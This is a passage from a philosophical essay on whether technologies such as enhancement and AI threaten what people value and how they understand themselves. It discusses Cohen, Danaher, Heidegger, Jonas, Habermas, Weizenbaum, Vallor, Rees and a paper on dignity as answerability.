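Cohen applied his view to biotechnology, saying that he would not want genetic manipulation to remove all of humanity's bad features, envy included, because they are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues conclude that this is not a general case against human enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to improve people beyond good health, partly because some enhancements would conserve existing things. In one of their examples, Charles's pathological envy is wrecking his marriage to Charlotte, and therapy has failed. A drug that reduced his envy would alter an existing feature of Charles to save an existing marriage. Drugs that slowed ageing would likewise preserve memories and abilities that people now lose. They think Cohen's view still gives a reason to be wary of sudden and radical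 changes, and perhaps of synthetic replacements for parts of the body.

Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, goes further and argues that conservatives should make enhancement a priority. He starts from the premise that we ought to keep our present values even if a future set might be better, and argues that automation and AI threaten them in three ways: they take away work through which people gain mastery and standing, they make government decisions that citizens can't follow, and they weaken the link between effort and result on which personal achievement depends. His main example is a surgeon who has spent a lifetime acquiring precise motor skills when her hospital buys robots that are more precise and never tire. The hospital could instead have invested in drugs to steady her hands and improve her concentration, so that patients did better and she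 remained a surgeon.

Danaher considers the obvious alternative of resisting both the robots and the drugs. He admits that this would probably be ideal for a conservative, since it would conserve more, but he rejects it as unrealistic because automation is built into the incentives of capitalism and is already widespread in everyday life. The same conservative premise could therefore lead one hospital to ban the robots and another to medicate its surgeons, depending mostly on whether each expects a ban to hold. Danaher also discusses the objection that automation may advance faster than biomedicine. He replies that this makes enhancement more urgent, but the drugs would still do little for surgeons if they arrived after the robots had taken over.

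Danaher's argument also shifts from valuable things to values. He introduces Cohen's view with a dog owner who keeps Fido when offered a dog that would be an even better companion, but he then argues for conserving values such as achievement and meaningful work. Cohen's point was that we should care about Fido, not only about the kind of value Fido has. Giving surgeons chemically steadied hands and implanted sensors might preserve the value of skilled work while replacing the practice they now know. Whether Cohen's argument supports protecting that practice depends on whether the change would be organic, and surgeons could reasonably disagree about that.

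### Bias, injustice and privilege

Psychologists have found that people often prefer whatever they already have for no good reason. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this bias in 2006. Someone who opposes changing a thing in one direction should say whether changing it in the opposite direction would improve it and, if not, why the present position happens to be the best one. The test works well against a person who claims that the choir is worth more than the orchestra. It works less well against Cohen, who grants that the orchestra is worth 12 and the choir 10 but wants to keep the choir anyway.

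A critic can still say that the wish to keep the choir comes from the same quirk of the mind. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, describes another explanation, that the old thing's history may make it more valuable, so that the choir was worth 13 all along and a maximiser would keep it too. To rule this out, Sass imagines an old building and a new one that is better by a thousandth of a unit, counting everything, including history. Many people would still keep the old one, but the critic can answer that they haven't truly imagined the new one as better. O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, agrees that Cohen's own cases fail to support his thesis over its rivals and offers a purer case. A valuable thing either has always existed and is destroyed at a certain moment, or comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. Anyone who prefers the second,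 in which nothing is destroyed, has a conservative intuition that extra value can't explain. Quigley doubts that such an abstract preference could explain the strength of everyday attachments, and he seems right. For the choir, his appeal to contentment is the better reply, because a tendency can be worth having whatever caused it.

This view is harder to defend when the practices are unjust. People have loved duelling and all-male clubs, which had internal goods and long histories. According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen answers that justice always overrides the conservative bias. Nebel argues that some things are not worth caring about for their own sakes. Nobody has reason to want things to go well for the Nazi Party, for example, even though things can go well or badly for it. Quigley adds that losing an unjust way of life can still harm people who became attached to it innocently, though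 this harm doesn't justify keeping it.

Cohen's answer may concede more than he intended. He held that justice requires removing the effects of sheer luck on how people's lives go. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, argues that this egalitarianism conflicts with an appreciative attitude to the world as it is. If justice requires that much and always takes priority, few practices are safe. If robot surgeons brought good operations to people who now get none, justice would favor using them, and the human surgeon's claim would fail however large *k* was.

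Many of the practices that philosophers like to defend are enjoyed by only a few people. Cohen replaced All Souls with an invented college in the first published version of his essay, because of a fear that readers would mock it as special pleading for his own elite institution. The later collection restored the real college, according to the *Editor's Preface*. There is a serious question about who loses when such practices are protected. If the town keeps a choir worth 10 and goes without an orchestra worth 12, the singers keep what they love, but people who can't sing may lose out. Nebel is right that one person can have reason to protect what another values, but that doesn't make the reason strong enough to outweigh poorer music for everyone else, let alone worse surgery. The conservative's best reply is that such conflicts are less common than they seem. The bias applies only when the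 new thing would destroy the old, and a town can often have both loudspeakers in the square and a choir in the church.

### Conserving an idea of ourselves

Cohen's remarks about envy concern human nature itself. Pugh and colleagues think they have an advantage over older defences of human nature, which had to explain why the results of blind evolution should be sacred. Cohen thinks our present nature deserves some loyalty because it exists and is ours, and that a different one would have deserved the same. This reasoning might also apply to a conception of human nature, since it too exists and people have inherited it and grown attached to it. Sass counts ideals as part of a cultural heritage, and suggests that a constitution may be valuable for its own sake because it embodies a nation's ideals. The old belief that people who sing together are expressing something might be valuable in a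 similar way.

Quigley's version of conservatism fits this suggestion easily, since people can be as familiar with an idea as with a house. Nebel's fits it badly, because it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for a belief. A conception, unlike a choir, may also be false. The townspeople could keep singing because they cherish the choir, and they could preserve the old idea of singing in their hymn books and teach it to their children as part of the town's history. But they couldn't keep believing it merely because they cherished it, so a defender of the old conception needs some reason other than the fact that people already hold it.

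## The view that humanity's understanding of itself is what is at stake

One such reason would be that people who misunderstand themselves lose more than a cherished belief. Heidegger makes the most radical argument for this in his 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology*. He thinks modern technology has already cut people off from what they are, and that this danger comes before any that deadly machines pose.

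### People as a stock of resources

Heidegger accepts the ordinary view that technology is a means to human ends, but thinks this view leaves out how things appear to the people who use a technology. When a silversmith makes a chalice for a religious rite, silver, shape and purpose come together in something that was not there before. Heidegger calls this "bringing-forth", and he also applies the term to a flower that opens by itself. He considers bringing-forth a kind of revealing, which means letting things show themselves as what they are.

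Heidegger argues that modern technology also reveals things, but by making demands on them. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing. A mining company sees a tract of land as a coal deposit, and stockpiles the coal so that its heat is ready when a factory needs it. The old wooden bridge over the Rhine joined two banks and left the river alone, whereas the hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger adds that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape only as a sight on call for tour groups.

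Heidegger uses "standing-reserve" for whatever appears as a stock waiting for further use. He calls the way of revealing that makes everything appear as stock "Enframing". No machine is an instance of Enframing, and nobody invented it, although it happens only through what people do. He finds its first signs in seventeenth-century physics, which treated nature as a system of calculable forces long before power stations existed.

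Heidegger argues that people also start to appear as stock. He points to the phrase "human resources" and to talk of a clinic's supply of patients. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather did, but he now works for a timber industry that supplies paper mills. The mills supply newspapers, whose readers supply opinions on demand. A town council would treat its choir as stock if it listed the choir with the loudspeakers under "audio capacity" and booked whichever was free.

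According to Heidegger, people never become mere stock, because they also order other things as stock. But they can come close to it while thinking of themselves as lords of the earth. Everything they meet then seems to be something they made, so they believe they meet only themselves. Heidegger thinks that in fact "precisely nowhere does man today any longer encounter himself, i.e., his essence."

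Heidegger describes the human essence as man's "needed belonging to revealing". Things can show themselves only to someone, and human beings are needed for that. To encounter one's essence is to notice that one stands in this relation to the world and did not create it. This essence differs from human nature, which would be intact even in people who saw everything as stock, since they could still learn languages and grieve for their dead. It also differs from a conception of ourselves, because it does not depend on what anyone believes about it. Heidegger warns that the essence of technology is the way technology holds sway over time, not a feature common to all machines. He does not say the same of the human essence, but he also describes it as a relation, not a list of traits.

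This explains why he puts the danger ahead of lethal machines. Survivors of a bombing can still see a river as something other than a power supply. Under Enframing, people may come to see it only as a power supply and not notice the loss. Trying to master technology would not help, in his view, because someone who wants to master it still regards it as an instrument. He puts some hope in reflection and in art, since the Greeks used one word, *techne*, for both craft and art.

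Heidegger describes something that many people recognise, but it is hard to think of evidence that would count against his account. He also treats the timber industry and the power station alike, so his account doesn't help a town decide which machines to accept. If revealing needs human beings, a war that killed everyone would end it altogether. The danger he describes may come earlier than the danger from lethal machines, but he has not shown that it is worse.

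### A duty to the idea of Man

Extinction matters much more to Hans Jonas in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). He had studied under Heidegger, but he asks what people owe to the distant future. He argues that earlier moralists assumed there would always be human beings and that nature would outlast anything they did to it. The chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* marvels at man for wearing away the Earth with his ploughs, yet calls the Earth deathless and unwearied. Ethics could therefore confine itself to neighbours and contemporaries. Now that technology can damage the whole biosphere, the existence of future people depends on what present people do together.

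Jonas thinks Kant's ethics can't produce a duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist. Kant asks whether someone could will, without contradiction, that everyone act on the same principle. But there is no contradiction in the thought that humanity might end, or that people alive now might sacrifice the existence of later generations for their own happiness. Jonas therefore proposes a new imperative that the effects of people's actions be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thinks only metaphysics could ultimately justify it. Theis (2019) explains in *The Ethics of Responsibility* that Jonas took the same position in his major 1979 book, where he asked why human beings should exist at all.

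The word "genuine" adds a second duty to the duty to ensure that human beings exist. Jonas wants the future world to contain "a mankind worthy of the human name". *Hans Jonas' Image Theory* (Fossa and Franzini Tibaldeo, 2024) quotes a passage from the 1979 book in which he says that we are, strictly speaking, responsible to "the idea of Man" and not to future individuals. This idea requires that people exist who embody it. Because it is the reason there should be human beings, it also determines how they should be. Fossa and Franzini Tibaldeo take this to mean that people should be able to recognise values that do not depend on their own will, and to take responsibility for them.

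Survival alone could not satisfy this duty. Suppose a drug kept billions of people healthy and calm but left them unable to wonder whether anything they did was right. The species would survive, but no one could be responsible for anything, and on Jonas's view the capacity for responsibility was the reason for wanting human beings to exist.

Jonas's own examples are milder. A school might give its pupils drugs to make them willing to learn, without appealing to their motives. Doctors might apply electricity to the brain to calm aggressive people, or stimulate its pleasure centres in people who have nothing to be pleased about. Even if everyone consents and there are no side effects, he thinks each such shortcut takes something from a person's dignity and is a further step on the road "from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems".

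Jonas also thinks that technology narrows people's picture of themselves even without drugs. The artificial world they have built needs constant management, which exercises and rewards the same inventive powers that built it. Other sides of human nature get less prestige and fewer resources. People come to see themselves mainly as makers, and he holds that this self-image shapes them as much as it reflects them.

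The idea of Man is a standard for judging the images people have of themselves, and its meaning stays the same. Fossa and Franzini Tibaldeo point out that the images change through history, and that some of them merely turn whatever people currently want into a model to pursue. People can lose sight of the idea of Man, perhaps for good, and Jonas fears that loss. Genetic engineering troubles him because it would let one generation remake its successors to fit whatever image it happened to hold.

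Unlike Cohen's conservatism, Jonas's view gives people a reason to keep a conception of human beings even if no one is attached to it. But he has to show that a standard independent of people's attachments exists and that people can know it, and he admits in the 1972 essay that he gets stuck here. Modern science, he says, gave people these powers and also destroyed the foundations from which they could have derived norms for using them. He wonders whether any ethics can restrain such powers without a sense of the sacred. Readers who reject his metaphysics may still think that a world of contented people incapable of responsibility would be a disaster, but they will need a different explanation of why.

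### The grown and the made

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) seeks an explanation that citizens of any religion or none could accept. He published the German original in 2001, while German politicians were debating embryo research and the genetic testing of embryos before implantation. His main target is "liberal eugenics", a policy that would let parents choose genetic traits for their children much as they choose schools for them.

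Habermas distinguishes moral questions, about how people can live together justly, from ethical questions, about who we are and want to be. He thinks moral questions have answers that everyone could accept, while the answers to ethical questions differ between people and cultures. He normally wants philosophers to leave ethical questions to the people concerned. He makes an exception for species ethics, which asks how people should understand themselves as human beings, whatever their culture. He thinks philosophers cannot stay neutral when that self-understanding is in doubt.

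Habermas starts from the everyday difference between what has grown and what someone has made. A carpenter imposes a design on wood, whereas a farmer, a doctor or even a traditional breeder has to respect the workings of a living thing that regulates itself. Parents who order traits to their own taste treat a future person as the carpenter treats wood. A doctor who corrects a terrible hereditary disease does not, because the doctor can reasonably assume that the future person would agree. Habermas therefore objects to genetic changes only when nobody can assume that the person would consent to their purpose, though he admits that the line between treatment and enhancement is blurred.

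Suppose parents choose genes for musical talent, and their daughter learns of it at fifteen. Habermas sees no harm if she loves music and makes their hopes her own. But if she would rather do something else, she finds that her own body was shaped by another person's plan. If her parents had only nagged her to practise, she could have argued with them and later come to terms with her upbringing. Parents bring up a child through reasons, even if the child does not yet understand them, but the daughter cannot argue with her genes. She may come to feel that she shares the authorship of her life with whoever designed her.

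Habermas supports this with ideas from the philosophers Helmuth Plessner and Hannah Arendt. Plessner distinguished between being a body and having one. The daughter ordinarily lives as her body, but she may now look at it from outside, as someone's product. Arendt saw every birth as a new beginning. Habermas suggests that people can think of themselves as starting something new partly because nobody else controlled how they began.

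Habermas also thinks designing a child damages what he calls equality of birth. Parents have always brought children into existence without deciding what they would be like, and although children depend on their parents for years, they outgrow it. A designed child can never outgrow having been designed or change places with her designer. Habermas acknowledges that real societies are full of domination, but people can find it scandalous only because they believe things could be different, and the relation between designer and designed cannot change.

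In his view, the parents don't violate any of their daughter's rights by doing this, and her neighbours may treat her as an equal. But it harms her own sense of being an equal and the author of her life, which she needs to make full use of her rights.

### Why Habermas offers only a reason for caution

Habermas does not simply call such design immoral, because morality, as he understands it, consists of rules that free and equal persons could all accept. If designing children changed who could regard themselves as free and equal, those rules could not be used to criticise the change, just as players can use the rules of their game to criticise a move but not a change in the rules.

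Habermas says that morality is embedded in species ethics, meaning that people follow moral rules because they already see themselves as responsible authors of their lives and as one another's equals. Morality gives them no reason to keep seeing themselves that way, or to want to be moral at all. Why they should do so is, for him, an ethical question, and he answers that life in a moral void would not be worth living.

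He insists that reason alone can justify equal respect, so it is valid even for people who don't hold the right view of human beings. A shared self-understanding makes morality stable. If morality also depended on it for justification, people with different world views could never settle a conflict on terms that were fair to all of them.

Habermas acknowledges that even if enhancement would undermine people's understanding of themselves, "we surely don't immediately have a conclusive moral argument", only a reason to proceed with caution and moderation. In a postscript from January 2002, he adds that such considerations lack the force of strong moral reasons, and he expects people to go on disagreeing about them. He claims only that some accounts of human beings fit better than others with our sense of ourselves as responsible, and that this counts in their favour, so citing him to show that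 a technology is wrong overstates his argument.

### Chance, choice and missing evidence

Many critics complain that nobody has shown that designed people would feel as Habermas fears. He raises the point himself, asking why they should not shrug and say "so what?", as people eventually did after Copernicus and Darwin. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher points to test-tube babies who have grown up, and argues that a society that designed children would not necessarily have trouble recognising them as equals. Wienmeister (2022) reports in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* that Nicolae Morar cites psychological studies that do not support this fear, and that Oliver Feeney says such arguments lack a sufficient empirical basis.

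Habermas replies that he fears the designed person would think less of herself, not that others would discriminate against her. But that is also a psychological prediction, and he supports it only with thought experiments. At one point he says only that we cannot rule out cases in which a child rejects her parents' plan. The same is true of children who stand to inherit a family firm, so he still has to show that the genetic case is worse.

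Wienmeister defends him by arguing that he is asking what sort of people we want to be, and that his critics misread him as asking what altered genes would do to people. On her reading, his argument does not depend on how far genes determine a personality. This answers those who accuse him of genetic determinism, such as Sruthi Rothenfluch, who argues that genes and surroundings shape a child together. Her reading also fits his text, since he says that the change would take place in the person's mind. But if the argument does not depend on how designed people would actually feel, it gives no reason to think they will suffer, and it appeals only to readers who already dislike the idea of such a relationship between parent and child.

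Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy raise a deeper objection, which Habermas reports in his postscript. They ask why it should matter to a person whether her genes came from a designer or from nature and her parents' choice of partner, since she had no say either way. A boy born tone-deaf can't reject his genes any more than the girl designed for music can.

Habermas answers that choosing a person's genes makes someone responsible for them. Nobody has to account for chance, but a designed person can demand to know why she received a gift for mathematics when athletic ability would have served her better. This is a real difference, but not obviously a difference in freedom, since she can do whatever someone who got the same genes by luck can do. His answer also covers more cases than he wants. He says that once people have the power to choose genes, anyone can regard their own genome as the result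 of somebody's act or omission. If so, a child whose parents left everything to chance also has someone to blame, and parents could not avoid responsibility by refusing to use the technology.

Elizabeth Fenton accuses Habermas of treating human nature as fixed and then inferring that it ought to stay as it is. Wienmeister rightly rejects this accusation. Habermas is worried because people can now change human nature, by which he means whatever in a person nobody chose. He says that he does not want to make it sacred, and he values genetic chance only for what he thinks it supports. The same reply works against some more general criticisms of arguments from human nature, on which Wienmeister refers readers to Allen Buchanan. But it leaves Habermas's argument entirely dependent on the claim that chance supports freedom and equality, which Nagel and McCarthy have given good reasons to doubt.

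Other critics say that nobody would refuse a better memory or higher intelligence. Habermas replies that parents cannot know whether such a trait will benefit a particular child, since an inability to forget can be a curse and a brilliant child may attract envy. This is a sensible warning against overconfidence, but it applies equally to other choices parents make for their children, such as sending them to expensive schools.

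Two further exchanges show that Habermas objects to one person fixing the course of another's life in a way she can neither answer nor undo, whether by genetic change or by other means. When Ronald Dworkin varied the conditions of the thought experiment, Habermas agreed that his objection would lapse if the daughter could painlessly undo the change or had chosen it herself. If her parents kept it secret, he thought they would only add deception to the original wrong. Defenders of genetic design also compare it to early training, as when parents drill a gifted child into a tennis champion or a concert soloist before she is old enough to refuse. Habermas concedes that such training can be as specific and irreversible as a genetic change, and says it is then open to the same criticism.

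### When nobody's genes change

Autonomous AI does not alter anyone's genome, so these arguments apply to it only as far as they do not depend on biology. Heidegger's argument does not depend on biology, but it gives autonomous machines no special importance. He writes that a machine, considered as standing-reserve, is "completely unautonomous" because it has its place only through what people order. A program that chose its own means would presumably still be standing-reserve, and the danger would be the same one he saw in the Rhine power station.

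Jonas extends his argument beyond genetics to drugs and electrodes. He objects whenever people use an impersonal mechanism to bypass "the human way of dealing with human problems." He cares most about whether people still deal with one another as responsible subjects, and a mechanism can prevent that without changing their bodies.

Habermas mentions intelligent machines twice in his book. He dismisses speculation about the superior intelligence of future robots as "adolescent", yet he lists it among the rivals to our understanding of ourselves as beings who answer to norms. He also describes engineers' visions of autonomous robots that make flesh-and-blood humans obsolete, and of "the intelligence of angels available on hard drives". Implants would fuse the grown with the made, while machine intelligence would bring what he calls a separation of "the productivity of the human mind from live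 subjectivity", producing the results of thinking without a living person who thinks. He leaves open whether these visions are fantasies or serious predictions, and uses them only as examples of how a technology could start to change humanity's understanding of itself.

Habermas's detailed arguments are harder to apply to AI. A girl who composes with the help of a program does not have a body shaped by someone else's plan. She can stop using the program and argue with the people who gave it to her. She and the program's designers were all born in the ordinary way, so equality of birth is not in question either. His general claim, that morality depends on people seeing themselves as responsible authors and as equals, does apply. Any technology that stopped them from doing so would be dangerous on this view, but he does not show that AI would.

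He gives a reason to doubt that the machine picture could do it alone. In a lecture printed in the same book, he argues that no scientific description can replace the point of view from which people hold one another to account, because it cannot capture the difference between what someone does and what they ought to do. In the postscript, he fears new practices that people get used to without noticing what they are giving up, and says that naturalistic world views are not what undermines morality. He also asks why complex societies should not drop their norms entirely and rely on mechanisms that steer people without them. By that standard, singers who believe they are only producing patterns of sound are in little danger while they still expect reasons from one another. He would have more reason to worry about a choir that kept its old beliefs about singing but let a system assign the parts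 and settle every dispute, until nobody thought to ask why.

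## Whether seeing ourselves as machines is a loss or a correction

Habermas doubted that the view of people as machines could do much harm on its own. Joseph Weizenbaum thought it was already doing harm, and that his own field was helping to spread it. He wrote ELIZA, the ancestor of today's chatbots, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist who lets the client do most of the talking. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, describes a simple program that searched each sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the keyword it found. "Everybody" ranked above "I", so a user who typed "I think everybody is tired of me" might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing about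 the world.

People confided in the program anyway, and Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly they became emotionally involved with it. He wrote that even short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures that pushed people toward an ever more mechanistic image of themselves.

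ELIZA's users, however, had treated a machine as a person, which is the opposite of the mistake of seeing people as machines. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests how one mistake could lead to the other. The title refers to the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. People learn what others think mostly through language, so when a model produces text that resembles human text, they may take this as evidence that it thinks as they do, and then redescribe themselves in the model's terms. Weizenbaum had already written in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) that if a computer understands any language at all, it is easy to believe that it has captured something of the essence of man.

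He replied that a working model is not a theory. An engineer can build a machine that rides a bicycle by shifting its weight to the left whenever it tips to the left, without learning much about how children ride. A program that converses well shows one way to produce conversation, but not that people do it that way. His point still applies to today's language models, but it removes only one argument for the view that people are machines, since the brain might be a computer of some other kind.

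Weizenbaum could accept that. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI, he pointed out that his book set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. Its intelligence would be alien to ours in some human matters, because it would learn from a different kind of life. In a late interview, Pörksen's *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he said that people do process information and that it is often useful to describe them that way. He objected to the claim that they are *nothing more than* information processors.

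Weizenbaum's main example was the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who wrote that a man, viewed as a behaving system, is "quite simple", and that the apparent complexity of his behaviour largely reflects his environment. Weizenbaum thought this view left no room for understanding someone as an autonomous person with deeply held values. "How does one insult a machine?" he asked. He feared that people would come to see one another, and themselves, as things that nobody could insult. He thought many surgeons already saw people this way, after years of seeing patients mainly as objects to cut and sew. He opposed computer psychotherapy, even if it relieved symptoms, because he thought patients would learn to regard themselves as objects.

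### What the word "superhuman" leaves out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor updates this argument for the age of ChatGPT. She argues that calling AI "superhuman" makes sense only to people who have first narrowed their idea of what a human is. At a conference in 2023, she asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. He answered by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

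Vallor rejects computational theories of the mind, but she considers them respectable and allows that the brain may ultimately perform some kind of biological computation. She was shocked, however, that Bengio seemed unwilling to say that human intelligence includes more than completing tasks. His website defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "most economically valuable work", though researchers used to define it as matching the human mind. Vallor points out that nobody calls a forklift superhuman, even though it lifts more than any person. She thinks Superman deserves the word because he also loves, doubts and grieves.

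If she is right, AI's successes are not evidence that people are machines, because the definition of intelligence already assumed that they are. Someone who defines intelligence as completing tasks learns something about a machine when it completes more of them, but nothing new about people.

The definitions, however, are less harmful than she suggests. Bengio was defining a kind of machine, and people can call a program superhuman at chess without thinking that human beings exist to play chess. Her better evidence is how audiences respond. When she says that ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, someone usually answers, "But so are we." She told Nautilus that some listeners also say people are not really responsible for what they believe, which goes well beyond the claim that the brain is a machine. But people who approach a speaker after a lecture are not a representative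 sample, and some may have held this view long before they used a chatbot.

Vallor also relies on claims about what machines lack. She calls language models "mindless toasters" and says they cannot make meaning. She does not rule out that engineers might build machine minds, so this part of her argument might not apply to future machines. Her point about definitions would still hold, because even a machine that had experiences would not show that completing tasks is all there is to being human.

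Vallor is more hopeful than Weizenbaum. She borrows the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that people often begin to value an activity again just when a technology has almost replaced it. Cooking gained prestige after the microwave, and treadmills did not end running outdoors. Vallor thinks the machine picture of human beings is so impoverished that it could likewise remind people of what it omits.

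### Turing's consolation

Other writers think that seeing ourselves as machines, or something close to it, corrects an old vanity. Turing (1950) discussed the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. He suspected that most people who thought about the matter found this objection appealing, especially intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than others do. He did not think it substantial enough to refute, and wrote that its supporters needed consolation, which they might seek in the transmigration of souls.

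Turing also explained why people feel sure that a machine will never fall in love, tell right from wrong, or do something really new. They have seen thousands of machines, all ugly and built for narrow purposes, and conclude that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Anyone who stakes human worth on such a list risks having to shorten it. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of finding God in whatever science has not yet explained. People once saw chess as a pure exercise of human intellect, but for decades no grandmaster has been able to beat the best programs. The paper also criticises the opposite strategy of insisting that a machine will never have true understanding, however well it performs. No test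 can refute this claim, because those who make it don't accept any performance as evidence against it.

### Three blows to human pride

People who think that seeing ourselves as machines is a correction often cite earlier corrections. Freud (1920), in *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, wrote that science had badly wounded humanity's self-love three times. In his account, Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that people descend from animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the ego "is not master in its own house", because much of what goes on in a mind is unconscious.

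Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, add AI as a fourth displacement, from the peak of intelligence. They expect denial and ridicule to give way to acceptance, as happened with evolution. The historian Bruce Mazlish had already predicted that people would stop drawing a sharp line between themselves and machines. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Fourth Discontinuity*, he held that people and machines differ only in degree.

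The historical argument is that people have repeatedly believed they were special and science has repeatedly proved them wrong, so they are probably wrong again. This induction has several weaknesses, starting with the case of Copernicus. *The great Copernican cliché* (Danielson, 2001) shows that most medieval thinkers regarded the centre of the universe as the bottom, not as a place of honour. The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides taught that things become darker and more inert the nearer they are to the centre. Dante put Satan there, frozen in ice. In 1486 the humanist Pico della Mirandola, writing on human dignity, placed humanity among "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world". Copernicus believed that God had made the universe for our sake, and his system raised the Earth to a place among the planets.

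Stoffel (2022) argues in *A Persistent Myth* that the tale of humiliation took its present form between about 1835 and 1925, partly under the influence of Darwinism and Freud's own ideas. He grants that the old astronomy was in a sense human-centred, but denies that this came from the Earth's position. Freud used the tale to explain resistance to psychoanalysis as wounded pride, but people also resent theories that are false.

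Without Copernicus, the induction rests only on Darwin and Freud, and two cases are little evidence for a law of history. Psychologists have also abandoned much of what Freud taught, though not the idea that much mental activity is unconscious. A rival induction supports the opposite conclusion. Weizenbaum and his interviewer Pörksen remark that people have described themselves in terms of clockwork, steam engines and electrical circuits. Some of these comparisons were useful, and the heart really is a pump. But nobody now thinks that any of those machines fully explains a human being, so perhaps the language model won't either.

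Even a sound induction would support only a modest conclusion. Darwin showed that people are related to apes, not that people are nothing more than apes. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the theorist Benjamin Bratton's version of the story, in which AI shocks us by showing that intelligence is not tied to human beings. That could be true even if people are not machines. To find out whether they are, we need evidence about people, just as Darwin needed evidence about species and could not rely on the precedent of Copernicus.

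Stoffel's history is more useful as a warning. In the flattering version, modern people lost their place in the cosmos but gained a better kind of dignity, based on intelligence rather than position, because they had been clever and brave enough to discover the truth. AI now challenges anyone who accepted that exchange, because intelligence was supposed to be a safe basis for their dignity.

### The old line between people and machines

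In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, Tobias Rees, who runs a studio that combines philosophy, art and technology, argues that AI has broken a distinction through which modern people have understood themselves. The distinction, which first appeared in the 1630s, separated human beings, who were open, evolving and intelligent, from machines, which were closed and determined and had no inner life. In his view, thinkers of the next two centuries built concepts such as creativity, freedom and subjectivity on this distinction.

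According to Rees, early AI programs left the line between humans and machines intact because they followed rules that engineers had written and failed when no rule applied. Today's systems learn and can answer new questions. Rees thinks they have a kind of agency without being alive or, as far as we know, conscious, so they fit on neither side of the line. He compares people who doubt that AI is "really" intelligent to pelicans who insist that only pelicans really fly, and dismisses their doubts as nostalgia for human exceptionalism.

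Rees says that early AI engineers tried to explain everything human in the vocabulary of machines, and he regards the new AI systems as a break with that project. He also thinks a person has to live a life and find their own way through it, which no AI can do for them. In his view, the concept of a machine has to change as much as the concept of a human being.

His history is too neat. He includes truth, knowledge and politics among the concepts that modern thinkers introduced to mark human uniqueness, but the ancient Greeks discussed all three. The slogan "Man is a rational animal" distinguishes people from other animals, not from machines. So AI may undermine one modern account of human uniqueness while older self-conceptions survive. Calling doubt nostalgia does not answer it, either. Weizenbaum made the same mistake about people who embraced the machine picture. He compared them to a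 patient who seizes on a humiliating interpretation as soon as the analyst offers it, and he took their eagerness as a sign of a crisis in civilisation. Some people may well want to be machines and others may badly want not to be, but their wishes are not evidence for either view.

### Worth without superiority

Weizenbaum, though alarmed himself, rejected the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that it matters a great deal whether people have something machines lack. When Pörksen suggested that the failures of AI might give people new confidence, Weizenbaum called the idea nonsense because it meant measuring people against machines. He said human dignity should not depend on how well a computer plays chess.

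*Dignity as Answerability*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, offers an alternative. It concedes that AI now matches or exceeds people on the behavioural versions of intelligence, self-control and sensitivity to norms, in the settings where institutions measure them. It concludes that nobody can defend human dignity as superiority any longer. The paper bases dignity instead on the burden of having to answer for what one does, which it calls "a position to occupy, not a property to claim".

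The paper also describes how people could lose the substance of this position. Where institutions judge only by outcomes, they prefer an AI's decision to a person's moral struggle, but they still want someone to blame. Suppose a hospital lets a program choose doses because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, and requires a nurse to sign each order. When a patient comes to harm, the nurse has to answer for the program's decision, although she had no time to check the dose and no authority to change it. Weizenbaum had feared the opposite, that no human being would be responsible for "what the machine says", so that nobody could challenge it.

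This new ground may be no safer from machines than the old, because answerability may be a property rather than a position. A hospital could declare its dosing program answerable, but the declaration would be empty unless the program could understand a complaint and take responsibility for what it had done. The paper bases human responsibility on a capacity it calls normative selfhood. People bind their identities to norms, so breaking a norm can make them lose their sense of who they are. The paper adds that the same capacity also produces moral rigidity and has led to atrocities. But a capacity is a property, and engineers may one day reproduce it. *Asymmetric Communication* denies that current systems can bear normative standing, but it also reports the opposing view that a sufficiently complex system could have everything moral agency requires.

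Answerability is still a better basis for dignity than superiority in one respect, because people lose their superiority as soon as something equals them but can share answerability with machines. If a machine joined the town council and had to justify its votes, the other councillors would still have to justify theirs. People who base their dignity on answerability therefore lose nothing if machines become answerable too. They have more to fear from arrangements like the hospital's, which can undermine their position even if the machine understands nothing.

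Basing dignity on the ability to answer for what we do would exclude newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, yet few would say that they have no dignity. Theories that base dignity on intelligence face the same difficulty. A defender could reply that dignity also belongs to those to whom others must answer, including babies. But then being answerable is not the whole of dignity, and the defender has to explain why we owe answers to babies and not to machines.

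### Truth and commitment

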